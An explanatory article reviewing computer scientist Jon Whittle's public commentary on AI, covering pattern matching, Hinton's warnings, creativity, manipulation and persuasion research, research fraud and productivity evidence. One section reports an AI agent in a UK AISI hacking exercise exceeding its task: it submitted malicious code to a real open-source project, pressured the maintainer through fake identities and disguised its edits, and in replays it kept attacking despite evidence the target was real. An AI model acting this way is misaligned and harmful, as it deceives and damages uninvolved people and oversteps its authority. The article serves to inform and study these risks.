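# Jon Whittle's public commentary on artificial intelligence

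## Who is Jon Whittle, and what does he tell the public AI is?

Jon Whittle is a computer scientist who has explained artificial intelligence to the Australian public since 2021. From July 2020 to November 2025 he directed Data61, the data and digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. He now teaches and advises organisations on AI at Melbourne Business School. He has written for The Conversation, a news site written by academics and researchers, and hosts a CSIRO podcast, Everyday AI. He often says that the truth about AI typically lies somewhere between the belief that it will solve every problem and the belief that it will end humanity.

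He studied mathematics at Oxford, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in the 1990s. His doctoral work was on getting computers to prove mathematical theorems, which he recalled on the podcast We Not Me (2026) as "very, very hard, at least at the time". He went from Edinburgh to NASA in California, where his job was to get AI to write code for spacecraft. He managed it only for very specific problems and gave up. He then pursued a research career in software engineering. He moved to Australia in 2017 and was dean of information technology at Monash University until he took over Data61. CSIRO's announcement gave his start date as 27 July 2020 (Donnellan, 2020). In 2021 the federal government tasked CSIRO with setting up a National AI Centre, and Whittle led its creation.

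His author profile at The Conversation still names Data61 as his employer, but he resigned and left on 14 November 2025, the same day as the head of CSIRO's manufacturing research, according to Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit*. CSIRO was cutting jobs at the time. Whittle did not respond to the magazine's questions. In April 2026, CSIRO decided to merge Data61 with Manufacturing into a new unit called Technology, according to *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026) by the CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's union.

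His main public work, by date:

- February 2021: an essay for The Conversation on how AI can learn to influence people's decisions, which also appeared as CSIRO's *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*.
- 2021: an opinion piece on Australia's place in AI research, *On AI 'we can't compete on scale, only expertise'*.
- January 2023: the first season of CSIRO's *Everyday AI*, six episodes on subjects such as music, health and space. A second season took in classrooms, dating and what becomes of people's data after they die, as CSIRO's *Introducing Everyday AI* describes.
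- May 2023: a Conversation essay with Olivier Salvado on Geoffrey Hinton's view of AI.
- Mid-2023: a Conversation essay on AI and productivity.
- 2023: the book *Responsible AI*, with Xiwei Xu, Qinghua Lu and Liming Zhu, and a short essay, "What is responsible AI anyway?", in ATSE and AIML's *Responsible AI* (2023), a report from two Australian research bodies that happens to share the book's title.
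- March 2025: a Conversation essay on AI as a help to scientists and a spur to research misconduct, which Down To Earth's *Jon Whittle* page lists among its republished articles.
- January 2026: *AI for Business* (2026), a guide for company leaders, with an audiobook in October.

Whittle appears to have published no essays in The Conversation in 2022, 2024 or 2026, though in December 2025 he mentioned two recent articles, one on whether AI is turning people into narcissists and one on pointless meetings. "Why are so many AI systems named after Muppets?" (11 December 2019) is a feature by The Verge, as the newsletter The Batch confirms, not by Whittle.

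### Pattern matching

Whittle dislikes the name of his own field. In mid-2026, on Melbourne Business School's *In Business with AI* podcast, he said that he hates the term "artificial intelligence" because it leads people to treat the technology as if it were human. "It's just large-scale statistical pattern matching," he said. (The slip is easy to make. In his 2021 opinion piece he remembered typing orders to kill an orc into a text game in the 1980s, and wrote that the computer "understood".)

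He had used almost the same phrase in January 2023, when he took questions from the public for CSIRO's *Artificial intelligence questions answered* (2023). There it follows a point he credits to Alison Gopnik, that children and AI have very different types of intelligence. Gopnik is a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, and she appeared on his podcast. The pattern-matching wording seems to be Whittle's own. Gopnik has argued that large models are a cultural technology, a means of passing on what people already know, and that asking whether they are intelligent agents is the wrong way to look at them.

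In Whittle's example, developers show a system many pictures of cats until it can tell whether a new picture shows a cat, but it still cannot recognise a dog. A toddler who has seen only one or two cats can recognise a cat of another colour in another setting.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns patterns in text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network, a very large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that might come next. During training, the text already contains the next token, so the developers can score each prediction. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is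 about 0.5 if *p* was 0.6, and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To write an answer, software picks a token according to the trained network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Nobody programs rules of grammar or facts about cats into the network. Whatever it gets right comes from regularities its weights have learned. "Statistical pattern matching" is a fair description of this stage of training, but it leaves out a later stage, in which developers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. This later stage rewards answers that work, whether or not they resemble anything in the training text.

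In 2023 Whittle drew a further, more doubtful conclusion. He said that systems like ChatGPT "don't have any knowledge about what they're doing", and that this is why they get facts wrong. But the training method does not determine what a network learns. Given the text "17 × 24 =", a network can assign a high probability to "408" because it has met that sum before or because its weights have come to carry out multiplication, and the training penalty is equally low either way. Since no training text contains every sum, a network that does well on new ones must have acquired something closer to a method. Whether that counts as knowledge depends partly on how the word is defined, and a description of the training method is not enough to settle it.

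### The reply to Hinton

Whittle's longest discussion of what AI is came in May 2023, just after Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had left Google. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Hinton now believed that AI was a new form of intelligence and might overtake ours.

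Hinton's main argument is that neural networks can share what they learn faster than people can. People can pass on what they learn only slowly, by talking, writing or showing. Copies of a neural network all have the same weights, so if each copy learns from different material, developers can combine the changes and give every copy what the others learned. Hinton imagined 10,000 networks sharing what they learn at once: "It's as if there were 10,000 of us."

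Whittle and Salvado (2023) agreed with part of this, even though Whittle talks of "just" pattern matching. They accepted that AI may be a different kind of intelligence, and objected to measuring it against people. They wrote that people tried for thousands of years to fly by flapping like birds, and succeeded once they found that a fixed wing works on another principle. Planes are no better or worse than birds, only different. AI has the advantage in memory, speed and any task that means assembling patterns from large datasets, while people have common sense and logic, learn quickly how the world works, and use far less energy. Whittle and Salvado advised regulators to worry less about defining AI and more about its consequences. By their account, an early attempt at regulation in New York in 2017 failed because auditors could not agree on which systems counted as AI.

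The comparison with flight is a good argument against the idea that a machine must think like a person to do a person's work, but it is a weaker answer to Hinton. A plane can carry hundreds of people across an ocean, which no bird can do, because it works differently. Hinton similarly argues that being able to copy what one has learned is both a difference and a large advantage. Whittle and Salvado quoted him on the 10,000 networks but treated the point as just another difference between the two intelligences. Whittle sees no evidence that AI will threaten humanity's existence any time soon, so he needed some reason to think the advantage would not prove decisive. The only one in the essay is a list of things people still did better in 2023, which included logic.

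Hinton has since gone further, telling Kantrowitz (2026) in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that he believes today's models are "already conscious". Whittle's warning against seeing a person in the machine seems stronger now than it was in 2023, because a system trained on human writing would talk fluently about an inner life whether or not it had one. Such talk is therefore poor evidence for consciousness, though that does not show that consciousness is absent.

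### From the Valentine poem to "its own version of creativity"

Whittle's verdict on ChatGPT is that it is really good at "mediocre copy". On Valentine's Day in 2023, his partner gave him two poems, one of her own and one by ChatGPT, and he knew at once which was which. He told The Brilliant, for its profile *Jon Whittle versus AI*, that ChatGPT's poem had better rhymes and metre, "but I couldn't see her in it". He also gave ChatGPT bullet points for a chapter of a children's book he was working on. It followed them exactly, in correct grammar, but he found no emotion or imagination in the result. When he had it draft his productivity essay from voice recordings, he was amazed at first, but he liked the draft less the longer he looked at it and kept only one sentence.

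By mid-2026, Whittle was saying instead that creativity is no longer uniquely human. He told the Melbourne Business School podcast that people had assumed for years that no machine could be creative, and that image generators had ended that myth. He said AI is probably still not creative in the way humans are, but there is a case that it has "its own version of creativity".

In January 2023, a month before the poems, Whittle was already telling CSIRO's readers that generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, excited him because it "arguably can be creative", so it would be too simple to call this a conversion. He had just used it for the podcast's theme tune. A musician fed snippets of music into the system, chose among the results and repeated the process. Whittle wanted different things from the AI in the two cases. The theme tune needed usable new material, which the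 AI supplied, while the Valentine poem had to be recognisably by one particular woman, a test that a gifted stranger's poem would also have failed.

The children's chapter is the better evidence of a real shortcoming, because there he was judging the writing itself. But it was one trial of an early ChatGPT, with a reader who knew where the text had come from, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Whittle has not quite settled the matter himself. At the end of the podcast in which he said that creativity is no longer ours alone, he wrote down one piece of advice for listeners that included the "spark of creativity" among the things that are deeply human.

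### Plateaus and rules

In the same interview, the dean of the business school asked Whittle about frontier models, the most capable systems available. Whittle said the field had spent several years betting on scale, meaning more data and computing power. He said there was some evidence that the models' intelligence, though still rising, was "kind of plateauing", and that more scale would not necessarily bring a step change. He agreed with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry's reliance on scale, that the next level requires new types of AI, and he named neurosymbolic AI as the candidate.

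The "symbolic" half of the name refers to an older tradition. Hinton explained in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that a symbolic system stores facts in an unambiguous notation and applies rules to derive new ones. Given that a magpie is a bird and that every bird has feathers, it concludes that a magpie has feathers. The conclusion is as reliable as the facts and rules used to reach it, but somebody has to supply them, which is the system's weakness. A neurosymbolic system joins a learned network to explicit rules in the hope of combining the network's breadth with the rules' reliability.

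Whittle's background is in symbolic AI. *An ML Editor Based on Proofs-as-Programs*, which he wrote with Bundy and colleagues, describes a program editor that grew out of his doctoral years. (ML here is a programming language, not machine learning.) The editor internally stored each function a user wrote as a logical proof, so that it could check, among other things, that the program would eventually stop. In January 2023 he was already hoping that researchers would find ways to put knowledge into pattern-finding systems, so his 2026 case for neurosymbolic AI reflects a view he has long held.

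His evidence for it is Claude, Anthropic's model. He said its big advances in coding came when the company put a harness around it, which he described as a set of rules about how to create software. A harness of this kind is ordinary software that gives the model access to files, runs the code it writes and returns the error messages. Harnesses help, but the models inside them also improved over the same months, and Whittle gave no reason for crediting the rules with the gain. He also said in this interview that AI tools had "a step change in capability" in the previous six months, which is consistent with a plateau only if the harness produced most of that change.

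Testing different models in the same harness would be one way to find out, but Whittle mentioned no such comparison and did not say what the evidence for a plateau was. His work may make it hard to see progress in the most powerful models. He said that Australian businesses could do 99% of what they need with Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, and didn't need the more powerful Claude Fable. When the cheaper model already does a task well, users will notice little difference with a better one, even if models are still improving.

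Whittle's use of "neurosymbolic" is also ambiguous. He applies the word to a language model with a harness, but that combination was already in wide use when he spoke (he said every software engineer he knows now relies on AI coding tools), so it isn't a new type of AI. If he means rules built into the model's own reasoning, as his call for new types of AI suggests, the success of Claude's harness is weak evidence for that approach, because the harness's rules are outside the model.

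### How far the word "just" reaches

Whittle's own career has some bearing on whether "pattern matching" limits what AI can do. Before he left NASA, he worked on getting AI to write code. He told Melbourne Business School's podcast that if anyone had asked him then whether today's coding systems and chatbots would exist within three decades, he would have said "no way, not in my lifetime". Large language models, which he calls just pattern matching, made these systems possible, with some help from the software harness around them. A programmer who asks Claude for a program usually wants one that does not exist yet, so the model has no complete program to copy.

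He gave a second case himself when discussing AI in science, the use that he thinks most needs frontier models. AlphaFold, a system from the company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and he said it did in a couple of hours what might have taken decades of experiments. AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes scientists had already worked out, and it is valuable because it can predict shapes that nobody had measured.

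One can still say that these systems match more general patterns, such as which kinds of code tend to work on which kinds of problem, but human programmers learn those too. In that broad sense, "pattern matching" is a tolerable description of how a system acquired its abilities, but it doesn't rule out anything the system might go on to do. Whittle's listeners would be right to conclude from it that Claude is not a person, but wrong to conclude, as the word "just" suggests, that problems above some level of difficulty must be beyond the machine.

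## Which dangers of AI does he take seriously?

Whittle worries much more about what people will do with AI than about what AI might do on its own. He told The Brilliant that there is "absolutely no evidence" of an existential threat from AI "any time in the near future", though he added that he "wouldn't hook up today's AI to the nuclear codes".

Ken Eastwood's profile has no date, but it refers to Whittle's mid-2023 essay on productivity as his latest, and the next one did not come out until March 2025. Whittle probably made the remark in 2023, about systems several generations older than those of 2026. He had also discussed the subject with Michael McLaren on the Sydney radio station 2GB in early May 2023, the week Hinton left Google. 2GB titled the recording *The growth of Artificial Intelligence could lead to killer robots*, but the summary does not attribute that prediction to Whittle.

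He himself raises more ordinary dangers. In the same profile, he described a system for sorting job applications that marked down people who had taken time off to look after children, because its developers had treated uninterrupted employment as desirable. He thinks such problems arise when about 80% of the people who build AI are men and they design for themselves without noticing.

### Hinton's case

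Hinton shares the worry about misuse. When he left Google, he said it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things (Fortune, 2023). He also fears what AI will do once it overtakes human intelligence, even if nobody misuses it. He told the BBC that AI might overtake human intelligence soon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*.

Hinton argues that an AI agent cleverer than its operators would be dangerous because of how it would pursue its goals. To reach a goal, an agent has to set itself smaller ones, and gaining more control over its surroundings helps with almost any goal. A system cleverer than its operators would be good at gaining control. It would not need robots to do this, because it could persuade people, having learned from everything they have ever written about manipulating one another. According to The Ethics Centre, Hinton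 puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%. That figure is a personal judgement. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said in the University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*.

Whittle and Hinton are partly addressing different questions. Whittle asks for evidence about the near future, while Hinton is arguing about systems that do not exist yet, so in 2023 both could be right. But a lack of observed cases is not very reassuring about a disaster that could happen only once, so the useful evidence is about the steps of Hinton's argument. The argument depends on AI that can outthink people, that takes harmful routes to its goals without anyone asking it to, and that has enough access to do serious damage. Whittle concedes the importance of access in his remark about the nuclear codes, since a system does not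 have to be cleverer than people to be dangerous if they connect it to the wrong thing.

Other dangers fall between extinction and a biased hiring system in severity. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 AI experts and concluded that AI is a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026).

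### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since produced evidence on whether AI will use harmful methods that nobody asked for. In July 2026 it set seven models a hacking exercise in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 9 of its 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

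AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst run, in which the agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

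Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task. AISI had misconfigured some of the task prompts, which made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent also behaved this way in some runs with the correct instructions.

One possible defence is that the model, which had referred to its targets as "personas", thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October 2026. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because a model can take in only so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clues or plain statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.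 They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the real internet.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. Yet after about four additions, if the researchers stopped and asked, it usually said the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

The model often gave poor reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, which any programmer who uses Claude might have. The researchers listed 15 such reasons, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task, but they lacked the information about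 Anthropic's training to confirm it.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's later models scored close to zero, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved less than the drop in scores.

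This evidence bears on Hinton's argument because a capable agent took a harmful route that nobody had asked for, and in the replays it kept to that route even when given every reason to think the victim was real. It doesn't show that AI will threaten humanity's existence any time soon, since the agent was trying to finish an exercise, one attentive maintainer defeated it, and all the tests were about hacking. "Absolutely no evidence" was defensible in 2023 as a remark about the systems of the day. It is still fair in 2026 as a remark about extinction, but there is now evidence for one of the steps that would lead to it.

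The incident also only partly fits Whittle's general view of AI's dangers. Weak governance contributed, because AISI gave the agents open internet access and didn't monitor them as they worked. It has since tightened both access and monitoring. But nobody misused the model, and AISI concluded that capable agents can do harm by exceeding their authority even when nobody intends it.

### Machines that learn to steer people

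Whittle had written about manipulation by AI five years earlier, in his February 2021 essay for The Conversation. (CSIRO's copy of the essay has a different byline, Donnellan (2021), but its closing advice is nearly word for word what Whittle said in the press release on the same research.) The essay described work by his own centre, Data61, and told readers where the team was based. Two of the three researchers behind the paper, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), worked there, and CSIRO (2021) quoted Whittle when it publicised the results. He did not co-write the paper, which came out within months of his arrival.

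The researchers first recorded people playing simple games. They used these records to train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the sequence so far, to predict a player's next choice. The trained network could then stand in for a human player.

Next they trained a second system, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. The adversary played against the stand-in repeatedly and earned points whenever the stand-in did what the researchers wanted, so the moves that worked became more likely. Training it on people directly would have taken much longer, as proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* explains. Finally, the researchers tried the adversary on people in three games.

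In one game, people chose between two squares 100 times, hoping for a reward. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose a particular square. Before each turn it set which square would pay, but it had to make each square pay 25 times over the whole game, so it could not reward the target more often. If the rewards had come at random, people would have chosen the target about half the time, but against the adversary they chose it about 70% of the time. One of its tactics was to reward the target until the player came to favour it, then use up the other square's rewards while the player was not choosing that square.

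Another game asked people to press a key when they saw a common shape and to hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes. Over a few hundred tries, it raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7, a 23% increase that Whittle rounds up to "almost 25%" in his essay.

The last game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of play money and could invest any part of it with the AI. The investment tripled, and the AI decided how much to give back. The researchers had it play selfishly, or aim for equal winnings, or play at random. The approximate results, with the person's share worked out by subtraction, were:

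| How the AI played | AI's winnings | Person's winnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishly | 270 | 145 | 415 |
| For equal winnings | 230 | 240 | 470 |
| At random | 190 | 260 | 450 |

The selfish AI earned 80 units more than the random one, while the person earned 115 less. The person's loss was larger than the AI's gain because people also invested less with the selfish AI. The AI that aimed for equality came very close to achieving it and led people to invest the most. People still earned slightly more with the random AI, because it gave back more than an equal share.

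Whittle wrote that these were "limited and unrealistic situations" and that there was no need to worry about a machine takeover "just yet". That is a fair summary, because the adversary controlled everything its opponents saw and they had nothing of their own at stake. Amir Dezfouli, who led the research, was more excited, telling CSIRO that the implications were "potentially quite staggering".

The trust game supports Whittle's conclusion that the technology can serve good or bad ends and needs proper governance. The same method produced a selfish player and an even-handed one, and the only difference was what the researchers chose to reward. Tongliang Liu, a machine learning lecturer at the University of Sydney, made a similar point in *A new study shows AI can learn to manipulate human behaviour* (Hawkes, 2021), saying that AI could not manipulate anyone unless an engineer had developed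 the algorithm to do it. That was true of the system in these games, but Mythos 5 set about deceiving a maintainer although no engineer had built it to do so.

### From clicks to opinions

Getting someone to click on a square is very different from changing their mind. Researchers were already trying to influence people through conversation in 2021, but their tools were crude. In one game that proto.life described, a program tried to make its human opponent say a secret word, while the opponent tried to guess the word without saying it by accident. The program only repeated Reddit comments that had once led another user to use the word. It still won 46% of games and lost 10%.

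Large language models have made such experiments far more realistic. In *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with a chatbot. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect on people's opinions by as much as 51%, and instructing it to use a particular strategy did so by as much as 27%. The most persuasive chatbots filled the conversation with factual claims, but when the researchers checked 466,769 claims, they found that accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose.

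In *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported tests of how well chatbots persuade voters. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of campaign advertisements in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

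These studies weaken much of the case for calling the danger unrealistic, though a volunteer who has agreed to talk to a chatbot is an easier audience than a voter who can ignore it. They also suggest that the danger works differently from the way Whittle's essay describes, in which a machine analyses each person's habits to find the weak spots. Hackenburg's team found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little compared with training and instructions. A chatbot that persuades mainly by producing many plausible facts needs little information about the person it is talking to, so the privacy and consent rules that Whittle recommended in 2021 would not do much to stop it. But people chose what these chatbots argued for and trained some of them to be more persuasive, so the experiments fit his concern about misuse well.

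### Fabricated science

In March 2025, Whittle wrote an essay with Stefan Harrer, who directed CSIRO's programme on AI for science. In *AI can be a powerful tool for scientists*, Whittle and Harrer (2025) argued that generative AI makes research much easier to fake. A dishonest author once had to invent data, write a paper around them and find supporting references, but a chatbot can do all of this in minutes. Whittle and Harrer imagined made-up clinical trials and gene-editing data altered to hide bad results. Some scientists also use AI to review others' papers, so in the extreme case one AI would write a paper and another would approve it.

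Their main example is weaker than it sounds. They cited two researchers who had used AI to generate 288 "complete fake academic finance papers". Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov, who ran that experiment, used real data. They searched more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns, kept the 96 that passed strict statistical tests, and had a language model write three papers about each. Each paper had a different invented theory to explain a result that was already known, and some of the references were invented too. This is misconduct, and AI makes it very easy, but the essay's warning is about fabricated data.

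Whittle and Harrer also reported that retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper it has published, passed 10,000 in 2023. AI did not cause most of these, and Whittle and Harrer did not say it had, though their essay on AI and misconduct could easily give that impression. Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* that year that more than 8,000 of the retractions came from a single publisher, Hindawi, which was removing papers that had passed through corrupted peer review. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and journals usually take months or years to retract a paper. The figure is better evidence that scientific publishing was already easy to cheat, which makes a tool for cheating faster more worrying.

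They called for a code of conduct to enforce responsible use of AI in science, along with suitable policies and guardrails. They did not say who would enforce the code or how anyone would detect a well-made fake. They insisted that science should not discourage the use of AI, since the benefits are large and the trouble comes from "a relatively small number of rogue actors".

Whittle gives the same diagnosis for manipulation, but the essay contains a counterexample to it. Whittle and Harrer note that AI can also fabricate results by accident, because a language model may make up an answer when it can't produce a correct one. They cite a study in which 52% of an early ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, and human oversight failed to correct them 39% of the time. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but a scientist who misses one can still publish a false result without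 breaking any code of conduct.

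## Does he think AI makes organisations more productive?

Whittle thinks that AI makes most people faster at some of their tasks, but that few organisations have become more productive as a result. He blames this mainly on how organisations work. Most of the later evidence supports him, although he slightly misinterpreted several of the figures he has used.

### AI in a "dumb organisation"

He first made the argument in June 2023 with Stefan Hajkowicz, a colleague at Data61. Australia's productivity growth was at a 60-year low, and Hajkowicz and Whittle (2023) were responding to some commentators who saw ChatGPT as the cure. They argued that AI cannot fix inefficient processes, poor governance or a bad culture, and that in a "dumb organisation" it will only help people "do dumb stuff more efficiently". A friend of theirs, a senior manager at an engineering company, used ChatGPT to write reports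 that management kept requesting but that he was sure they never read.

That example supports a slightly weaker claim than theirs. If the manager spends the saved time on engineering, the company gains something, though it would gain more by cancelling the reports.

As evidence of AI's benefits, they cited a 14% productivity increase among customer service agents and a 46% increase that the bank Westpac claimed for its software engineers. Each figure covers only one kind of job. They contrasted these gains with 62 studies that had used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans, none of which was usable in clinics, mostly because of problems with the data. The 62 came from a 2021 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Michael Roberts and colleagues, who had started with more than 2,000 papers and kept those that passed a quality screen. The review is good evidence that poor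 data can ruin an AI system, but it concerns published research and has little bearing on whether AI makes an organisation more productive.

According to the essay, successful uses of AI meet a clear need, fit into the organisation's wider processes and don't interfere with employees' other tasks. They also have good data and follow ethical principles. Hajkowicz and Whittle didn't compare successes with failures to arrive at this list. Part of it is also nearly circular, since a system that fits in well and doesn't disrupt other work is already a success.

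### Faster workers

Whittle returned to the subject in July 2025, a month before a national round table on productivity, with an essay that distinguished three levels of productivity (Whittle, 2025). Individual productivity is how efficiently a person completes tasks, organisational productivity is how well an organisation achieves its goals, and national productivity is usually measured as economic output per hour worked. He discussed the same research on ABC Radio National that August, according to CSIRO's *The truth about AI and productivity* (2025).

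He found mixed results for individuals. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. He correctly reported its finding that people working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it.

He also wrote that some 750 people at Boston Consulting Group had completed tasks "18% faster with generative AI". The main result in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) is that consultants with AI were 25.1% faster. The researchers divided 758 consultants at random between two exercises. In each, some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with a short introduction to using it well. The 25.1% comes from the first exercise, which was to invent a shoe and plan its launch in 18 small tasks. Consultants with AI also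 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, and graders rated their answers 32% higher on average in the published version.

An 18% saving does appear in the paper, but in the second exercise. The researchers had designed that one so that GPT-4 would go wrong unless the consultant guided it, because the right answer depended on details buried in interview notes. Here is how the groups did:

| Second exercise | Time saved | Correct answers |
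|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | about 70% |
| GPT-4 with introduction | 30% | 60% |

Whittle's figure therefore understates the gain on work that suits AI, and it comes from an exercise in which AI led more people to the wrong answer. He could have used that result in the next part of his essay, where he argues that AI doesn't always make individuals more productive.

His third positive example was a study of about 5,200 customer support agents, who resolved 14% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. Less experienced agents improved by 35%. The study, by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, was also the source of the 14% figure in the 2023 essay. Among the consultants, those with below-average skills likewise improved more, by 43% compared with 17% for the rest. Conversable Economist's *some evidence on ai productivity and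 labor markets* (2026) describes this narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers as a recurring result.

Whittle cited a survey of 2,500 professionals in which generative AI "increased workload for 77% of workers". Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, commissioned the survey, and one of the report's recommendations is to hire more freelancers. *From Burnout to Balance* (Monahan and Burlacu, 2024) states that half of the 2,500 were executives and a quarter were freelancers, so at most 625 were employees who used AI. The 77% is the share of those employees who said AI had reduced their productivity and added to their workload "in at least one way", such as time spent checking its output. Someone who spends ten minutes checking a draft that saved an hour could truthfully agree with that, so the survey doesn't show that AI made most of these employees less productive overall.

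Whittle's last example was a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. He wrote that CSIRO had studied its use by 300 employees of "a government organisation", and that most reported a benefit while 30% did not. The organisation was CSIRO, and Whittle was one of the researchers. *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 300 people received licences but only 177 answered the survey at the end. Respondents decided for themselves what "productivity" meant. They found Copilot helpful for structured tasks such as summarising meetings and drafting emails, but its advanced functions less so. The trial is decent evidence of how staff felt about the tool, but the researchers did not measure staff output.

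### Why the gains may not add up

Whittle had much less evidence about whole organisations. He cited an OECD estimate that AI raises their productivity by between zero and 11%, and a 2022 analysis of 300,000 US firms that found no significant link between AI and productivity, though it found one for robotics and cloud computing. Neither covers generative AI, because the OECD's range is for older systems built for one industry's tasks and the US analysis appeared the year ChatGPT came out. He also mentioned gains in Germany, Italy and Taiwan, and warned that it may be impossible to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in a business.

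Workers can get faster at a task without making their organisation much faster. Suppose a company takes ten hours to prepare a contract, two of them for drafting. If AI halves the drafting time, the contract takes nine hours, so the company saves at most 10%. Even instant drafting would save only 20%. In general, making a step *k* times as fast saves *s*(1 − 1/*k*) of the total time, where *s* is the step's original share of that time.

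The saving can also be zero. If one lawyer has to approve every contract and is already approving the most they can, five a day, faster drafting will lengthen the lawyer's queue but the company will still finish five contracts a day.

Another reason Whittle stresses is that work expands to fill the time saved. People who answer emails faster receive more replies. On the We Not Me podcast, he added that managers may come to expect more, which could make work more stressful. He would like AI to slow people down and give them room to think, an idea he takes partly from computer scientist Cal Newport's book on "slow productivity". In 2025 he called this "the real untapped opportunity", but gave no example of an AI system that does it. He admitted on the podcast that he doesn't have the answer.

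### "A bit of a red herring"

By mid-2026, Whittle was telling companies to think less about productivity. He said on Melbourne Business School's podcast that AI can raise personal productivity by 5% to 70%, depending on the task, but that the gains for organisations are "not yet here". He also called productivity "a bit of a red herring", because a company that uses AI only for efficiency is "just getting faster at the things that you already do". He thinks the bigger opportunity is to do things that were impossible before.

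His favourite example comes from his time at Data61, where his teams built an underwater glider that finds crown-of-thorns starfish, a pest on the Great Barrier Reef. He recommended it by saying it was ten times as efficient as a human diver, which is a claim about productivity. By his own 2025 definition, an organisation becomes more productive when it gets better at achieving its goals, whether by speeding up old work or by starting something new. His advice makes more sense as a warning against confusing productivity with speed.

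He also tells companies that for every dollar they spend on technology, they should budget ten for training, managing the change and other "intangibles". He credits the ratio to Brynjolfsson, without naming a publication, and says it was about digital transformation in general.

The likely source is "Intangible Assets", a 2002 paper by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. They compared the stock market value of large American firms with what those firms owned, and found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with roughly ten dollars of market value. Since the equipment accounted for only about one of those dollars, they inferred that the rest reflected assets missing from the accounts, such as skills and better ways of working. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may buy more computers. The ratio is also based on what investors thought firms were worth after years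 of accumulating assets, rather than on what the firms had spent. The paper supports Whittle's general point that the technology is the smaller part of the investment, but it doesn't establish ten to one as a rule for an AI budget.

### What happened to software

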